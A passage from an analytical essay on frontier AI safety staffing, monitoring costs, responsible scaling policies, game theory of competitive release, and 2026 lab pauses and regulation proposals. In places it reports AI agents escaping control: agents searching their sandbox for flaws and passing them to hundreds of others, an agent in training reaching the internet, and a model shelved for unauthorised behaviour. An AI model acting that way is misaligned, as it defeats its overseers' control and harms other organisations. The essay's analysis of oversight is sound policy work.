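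Engineers who change teams also need time to learn the work. The pipetting experiments suggest that inexperienced people can make many more errors even in a simple, repetitive task. Judging whether an agent is trying to escape is much harder. A company that adds staff a few weeks before a release may not get the full benefit until after the release.

#### The cost of monitoring

OpenAI's figure for monitoring, about 20% extra computing power, is more useful. Constantin reports that the company now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If training uses 100 units of computing power, monitoring adds 20, a sixth of the total. With a fixed number of chips, OpenAI could therefore do about 17% less training on monitored runs.

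That is equivalent to losing nearly nine weeks of training a year, whereas OpenAI paused some training for only two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. A company might therefore not pay for monitoring just to avoid losing training time. The case for monitoring is much stronger if we also count the harm to other organisations, or the chance of something worse than the July breach.

OpenAI blamed its lack of monitoring in July on underestimating the model, not on cost. But a company has to decide which models are worth monitoring only if monitoring is expensive. If monitoring added 1% to costs instead of 20%, OpenAI could monitor every model and would depend less on classifying each one correctly. Money spent on making monitoring cheaper could therefore protect against under-classification as well as escapes.

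#### Time to test

Developers also decide how much time testers get. Anthropic's experience with a late round of tests suggests that tests run to a tight deadline can miss some of a model's ability, although this is a single case and Anthropic judged the improvement itself.

The time a test needs also depends on the answer. OpenAI took only a few days in August to decide that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. One impressive attack can justify that conclusion, whereas testers who find nothing may have stopped too early. CDC staff made this mistake when they checked the anthrax plate after one day, saw no growth, and concluded that the samples were dead. A company that has to release a model quickly should therefore be more suspicious of a reassuring result than of a worrying one.

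### A minimum number of safety staff

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic calls these goals "ambitious but achievable" and does not treat them as firm commitments. Williams and Freund believe a minimum would cost relatively little and make the company more accountable. They wrote for the research blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, but the proposal is their own.

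A commitment of this kind is easier to check than a promise to reach a safety goal. A research project can fail despite everyone's best efforts, and outsiders may not know whether the company tried hard enough. They can more easily find out whether 50 people worked on it. A minimum would also make it harder for the company to move staff to safeguards before a release and quietly move them back afterwards.

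A company could meet a minimum number of safety staff by changing job titles. For example, it might count an engineer who mostly improves a product's reliability. A fixed number would also mean fewer safety staff per model each year as the company trained more models. A minimum for total spending has similar weaknesses, because a company could meet it without doing more work if the price of chips rose.

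Companies could instead promise to cover particular tasks, for example by guaranteeing that someone with the authority to stop a training run is always on duty. Each such post needs about five people, because a year has 8,760 hours and an employee who works 220 eight-hour days covers 1,760 of them. An outside reviewer could check the duty roster and test whether the person on duty answers an alarm. Anthropic already has an outside party review its compliance with the main procedures in its policy every year, and that review could include these checks.

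Even full coverage would not prevent every failure. OpenAI staff responded to alerts in both June and September 2026 but did not stop the agents at once. More people on duty might have led to a better decision in either case, but clearer rules about when to stop the agents might have done the same for less money. In his account of the anthrax accident, Frieden similarly ranks the lack of an approved plan above any other cause.

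### Where the comparison with laboratories breaks down

If a laboratory that stores anthrax waits 224 working days, or about ten months, for its inspection report, the organism is no more dangerous when the report arrives. If AI capability doubles every four months, the rate assumed earlier for illustration, the best models will become about six times as capable in that time. An AI inspectorate with the same staffing as the Select Agent Program could therefore do worse, even if its inspectors were just as good.

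Most laboratory accidents begin with a human mistake, such as a needlestick or a spill, and the number of mistakes depends on how much people handle the material. Unlike microbes, OpenAI's agents searched for flaws in their sandbox and passed what they found to hundreds of others. Halving human error might halve laboratory infections, but it would do much less against agents that need only one remaining flaw.

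Other lessons from the laboratories apply more easily because they don't depend on how fast the models improve. A company can require two independent checks before a model moves to a less restricted setting, as CDC planned to do with its samples. It can also make sure that test results reach senior managers and that its incident forms cover the right kinds of failure.

### How to test whether staffing matters

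Comparing companies' safety staffing with their number of incidents would probably give a misleading picture of whether safety staff prevent incidents. Organisations often add staff when they expect trouble or have just had some. CDC hired more inspectors after its 2014 accidents, and Anthropic moved people to safeguards before releasing a more dangerous model. Larger safety teams could therefore be associated with more failures even if they prevent them. Better-staffed teams may also notice more incidents, just as they may notice more misused accounts.

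Departures from safety teams are hard to interpret for a similar reason. People may leave because a company has become less careful, and that carelessness, rather than the empty posts, could explain a later failure. Outside ratings of companies, such as the AI Safety Index, can't separate these explanations unless the raters have detailed staffing and incident records.

A useful dataset would list every frontier training run and major test, including those that went well, and record for each who was responsible for safety, how experienced they were, how much time and computing power they had, and whether the system stayed in its tier. Independent testers would need to check some of the classifications, because a company with too few staff may never discover its own mistakes. Some of this information could be collected with little extra work through questions on incident forms about how many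 people were on duty and how many other alerts they were handling.

There would still be too few models to compare. If well-staffed teams misclassified 5% of models and poorly staffed teams misclassified 10%, a study would need about 430 models in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Leading developers produce far fewer frontier models than that in a year.

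Experiments could give an answer sooner. A company could stage harmless escapes at random times during training runs and compare how long it took someone to stop each run when different numbers of people were on duty. It could do this without sending anyone home, because staffing already varies between weekdays and weekends, but it would have to allow for other differences between those shifts. To study classification, it could give the same model to several teams with different amounts of time, staff and computing power, and see which teams found the abilities that would put the model in a higher tier.

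## Company and government decisions as evidence on incentives

A company with enough staff and computing power to keep a model in the right tier may still decide against it if a rival is about to release a similar one. As a simple game-theory example of this pressure, suppose developers A and B each have a model that belongs in a restricted tier and must choose whether to restrict or release it. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's, in arbitrary units.

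| | B restricts | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restricts, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by restricting. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by restricting. A does better by releasing whatever B does, and so does B whatever A does. Both release and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both restricted. The payoffs leave out harm to everyone else, which would make release worse for society but wouldn't change either company's choice.

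Now suppose that a developer who releases faces a penalty F, and that somebody detects the release with probability q. The expected penalty is qF. Releasing is worth one unit more than restricting in both columns, so the penalty changes the choice when

qF > 1

At q = 25%, F must exceed 4, a developer's entire gain from releasing alone. At q = 5%, it must exceed 20, so the EU's fines may deter little when detection is unlikely. F can be a lawsuit, lost customers or a government order, such as the one that took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June. A reward for restraint works the same way if it is worth more than one unit.

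Developers can also restrain each other. Suppose A restricts its model but will release it as soon as it learns that B has released, and the probability that A finds out is d. Releasing then gives B an expected payoff of 2d + 4(1 − d), or 4 − 2d. If d is above 50%, that is less than the 3 B would get by restricting its model too. A rival will almost certainly notice a public launch, but it may never learn about a model that a company uses only internally.

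### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic meant its 2023 policy to change these incentives. It hoped the policy would push its own staff to finish safeguards before a launch and encourage other companies to copy it. When a model reached a threshold, Anthropic hoped to use the evidence to persuade governments to require the same safeguards and competitors to adopt them, so that it would not be acting alone by the time it reached the most expensive tiers.

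Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy partly worked. Anthropic credits it with pushing the company to build better classifiers for ASL-3, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the EU now require frontier developers to publish such frameworks. But the thresholds did not produce agreement about the risks, and the US government moved towards promoting competitiveness and growth. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to meet them easily, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy and instead rewrote the policy in February 2026.

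The most disputed change was the end of the pause commitment. Anthropic had described the old policy as a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that language and turned protection at RAND's SL4, which covers routine state hacking, into a recommendation for the whole industry. It kept the protections already in place. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards that it could lower if rivals did not match them, and now starts with weaker ones that it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

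Anthropic's rewrite of its policy also removed a tier. The next research threshold had been a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and crossing it required a written case that the risks were acceptable. The new policy kept only the higher threshold, for a dramatic acceleration of research, and recommended the written case instead of requiring it.

#### When a costly tier discourages a declaration

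Anthropic's other argument was that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because a declaration could mean very expensive safeguards or a pause. The formula for restricting a model on incomplete evidence, p > B/(B + L), shows the size of the problem. With a loss 20 times the benefit, the cut-off is about 5%. But if the company would bear only a tenth of that loss itself, L is 2B from its point of view, and the cut-off rises to 33%. If the next tier also costs three times as much, the cut-off becomes

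3B/(3B + 2B) = 60%

A company could estimate the danger honestly and still wait far too long to act. When test results are ambiguous, it also has a reason to prefer the lower estimate.

Anthropic's later conduct fits this argument. In February it judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below its research threshold, despite growing doubts. In November it declared the threshold reached, based on a forecast. The policy then in force required reports and security work at the threshold, but a delay only in narrow cases. However, Anthropic's models had improved a great deal since February, the wording of the threshold had changed, and the company was about to sell shares to the public, which makes it legally risky to hide bad news. Any of these could explain the declaration, even if the lighter requirements played no part.

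#### The defence and the criticism

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a post that Williams and Freund summarise. He acknowledges that the biggest change was moving away from an implied promise to pause. He stresses how much effort ASL-3 took and considers sufficient regulation unlikely. Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This corresponds to the outcome in the game where one developer restricts and gets 1 while its rival gets 4.

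Every company can use this defence. Any developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals can conclude that the world is safer if it keeps going, but they can't all be right.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They reason that Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and rely on an exception, or drop it openly and publish more. In their view, the second would have rewarded the company for arguing that its models added little to the existing risk. They prefer the third, which Anthropic chose. They especially value the risk reports because these also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

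Williams and Freund still see a loss, because an actual pause would have hurt the company and so been a believable signal of danger, which might have moved governments to act. A report that finds the risk unacceptable and then justifies deployment would not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return.

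Other critics argue that Anthropic betrayed people who had relied on its promise. The old policy contained an exception, but only in a footnote, and Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic failed to correct the widespread belief that the promise was binding. They were less troubled than others, partly because they had never expected the company to pause, but that is little comfort to anyone who had joined or supported Anthropic because of the promise.

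### Clauses that allow a company to follow a rival

The exception became broader. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could loosen them if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to make a serious case to the US government for regulation.

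OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause, which lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). In the same document, OpenAI promises to hold back very capable models until its safeguards are sufficient, but the clause makes that promise less firm than it would seem on its own. Google DeepMind likewise treats the security of model weights as a task for the whole industry.

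There is some sense in these clauses. Once a dangerous capability is freely available elsewhere, restricting another copy prevents less harm. But a clause that any rival can trigger ties a company's standards to those of the least careful one. If each of five rivals has a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is

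1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

The company also judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, usually without seeing them.

Under its current policy, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if there is strong evidence that they are more effective and it can match them at a similar cost. The cost condition weakens this commitment, because a commitment matters most when the better safeguards are expensive.

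### Pauses and a shelved release

If the game were the whole story, no company would slow down alone. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both did.

| Decision | Length | Company's stated reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some frontier training, August | Two weeks; its largest run waited until 28 August | Hugging Face breach and early evidence on Astra | Astra released on 3 September |
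| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments, August | Several weeks | Better alignment and security | Claude Opus 5.5 released on 22 September |
| OpenAI halts training and evaluation of its most capable models, September | Until 1 October | An agent in training reached the internet | GPT-6 Cyber released on 5 November |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | This version did not go out as planned | Unauthorised behaviour | GPT-6.2 Astra in use by early December |
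| Anthropic delays initial training of its next model, November | At least six weeks, to January | Protection of the weights and better alignment | Smaller-scale research continued |

The shelved release is the most striking of these because OpenAI gave up a product rather than some training time. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. By early December, thezvi's regular AI newsletter described a later model in the same line, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the latest frontier model (*AI #197*). It is unclear how much OpenAI changed between the two versions.

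OpenAI also moved engineers away from products. Greg Brockman, its president, said the company had paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security drive, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

Anthropic announced its training delay on 30 November. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, considers a six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard. It had also paused general release of new frontier models and delayed full internal use of one. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow, and that the most sensitive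 models must now run on computing clusters with tightly restricted access.

Outsiders cannot easily check such a delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, says that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. But it notes that on 26 October the company disclosed in its share prospectus a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even this critic believes that Anthropic moved something.

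#### What the companies may have been responding to

Safety findings are the best-supported explanation for OpenAI's decisions. Each decision came soon after a specific event, and the September pause ended after OpenAI had investigated and added new network blocks. Safety findings explain Anthropic's November delay less well, because Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it, and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard.

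Pressure from staff could explain decisions at both companies. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that many staff at the two companies think the strongest in-house models are now too dangerous to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. Leading AI researchers can easily find other jobs, so a company that ignores them may lose them. The effect of this pressure is hard to separate from that of the safety findings, since the staff are often the people who made those findings.

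Liability may have mattered too. American law generally holds a company responsible for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. A developer that kept running the same agents after they had broken into another business would have a weak defense if the agents did it again. A lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX seeks to stop their AI development, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic cited liability as a reason for its pauses, though companies would rarely do so.

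Anthropic's stock-market listing could have encouraged it to move faster or to be more cautious. The listing, on 19 November, raised $81 billion, the most in any initial public offering. Investors want new models quickly, and Anthropic warned them in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. But investors in a company known for safety may also reward caution. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day the company announced the delay.

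That rise is poor evidence that investors reward caution. The index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy them. Amodei's essay also said that Anthropic was replacing outside software with programs it had built with Claude's help, which was good commercial news. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell on the same day.

The June export-control order had shown that the federal government could shut down a product overnight. Anthropic moved its training to January 2027, the month the Democrats were due to take control of Congress. A company that expects regulation has a reason to show good behaviour first, but no federal law required any of these pauses.

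The companies could have had more than one of these motives, and the public record doesn't show which mattered most. Internal minutes might, if they recorded what managers would have done without a listing or a change in Congress. Both companies kept releasing strong models, and each known pause was short compared with the few months that separate the leading developers. The pauses therefore show that a company will accept some competitive disadvantage, but leave open whether it would accept losing its place among the leaders.

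### Proposals for shared rules

A rule that binds every developer would remove most of the disadvantage of restraint. After the February rewrite, Williams and Freund argued that Anthropic should push harder for regulation, given its own reasoning. By June, Amodei was asking for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In July he, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published a plan. All three wanted independent testing and a US-led body, but they disagreed about Washington's role (Constantin, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, 2026).

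#### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called for slower AI progress so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that the Hugging Face breach had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought the 2023 calls for a slowdown had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, as they could from today's models.

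His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, as banks do with some of their supervisors.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic immediately promised to give evaluators full access, and OpenAI later did the same. In the game, evaluators make it more likely that someone notices a broken promise, including one about internal use. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that either company has provided full access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Amodei warned that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition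 law restricts deals between rivals to hold back products.

In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, before using it internally, and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models and audit companies. Evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Finally, the authorities could block training or deployment when a model reached a capability threshold without the safety and security to match. The last principle would put the if-then rule of the company frameworks into law and let someone other than the developer enforce it.

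Amodei wants companies to remain liable for carelessness even when they comply with such a law, and he wants states to be free to go further than it does in most areas. He still opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first.

Anthropic is trying out a 14-day waiting period of its own. If a new frontier model arrives every 120 days, a 14-day wait lets researchers use the newest model to improve its successor for 88% of that time. A 60-day wait reduces this to 50%, and a 90-day wait to 25%. The rule becomes stricter as progress speeds up. If models arrived every 30 days, a 14-day wait would take up almost half of the interval, and with a 60-day wait each model would be out of date before anyone could use it to improve the next one. Researchers could still work with older models during the wait, so progress would slow by less than these percentages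 suggest.

The gap between a 14-day wait and one of 60 to 90 days suggests how much less a company will do alone than it would accept if its rivals had to do the same. Amodei calls the shorter wait an experiment and may lengthen it. Safety and security research is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work qualifies.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls the proposals "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb fixed costs that startups and the makers of small custom models cannot. This objection is weaker if the law covers only companies near the frontier, as Amodei proposes, but it would apply again if the threshold stayed fixed while smaller models improved. Thezvi supports the principles but doubts that a required risk report would have much effect. Anthropic already writes one framework to satisfy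 California's law and another for its own use, and a less willing company could do only what the law requires.

#### OpenAI's thresholds and perplexity

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and said these limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for shared measures of this kind on 22 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

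OpenAI suggests placing the thresholds with the help of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, its perplexity over N tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and has published its models' progress on this measure.

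Perplexity is practical because it is one continuous number that testers can calculate without deciding whether an answer is good. But it depends on the choice of text and on how a model divides text into tokens, so companies would need a common test that none of them had trained on. It is also a poor guide to particular dangers. GPT-5.6-Cyber completes far more hard cyber requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI built it from, but a measurement taken before the extra training would have given both the same score. As a basis for tiers, perplexity is therefore useful in the same way as training compute, for deciding which models need a closer look. OpenAI itself wants to combine it with other evaluations.

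OpenAI would base the first threshold on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. This is a demanding condition for OpenAI too, since Astra's written reasoning is already harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The company has published neither a perplexity value for any threshold nor a minimum standard of monitoring. Altman described the proposal as a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

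OpenAI's main reason for supporting shared standards is the same as in the game. It says it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable rules, and that its September pause came at "a real competitive cost".

#### Google DeepMind and the White House accord

Google DeepMind's leaders have emphasized different things. Hassabis, now its chair, endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded him as head of the company in August, told the Financial Times that "being at the frontier is priority zero" (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He also promised to keep human oversight of AI systems that help build their successors. Their positions are compatible, but neither commits the company to waiting when a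 system reaches a threshold.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei sees it as support for steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and Ya Libnan reported that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

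Auditors could make broken promises much easier to detect. But even if they caught nine violations in ten, the penalty in the game would have to exceed 1.1 units to make restraint the better choice. The accord has no legal penalty, so any consequences for breaking it would have to come from customers, investors, employees or the courts.
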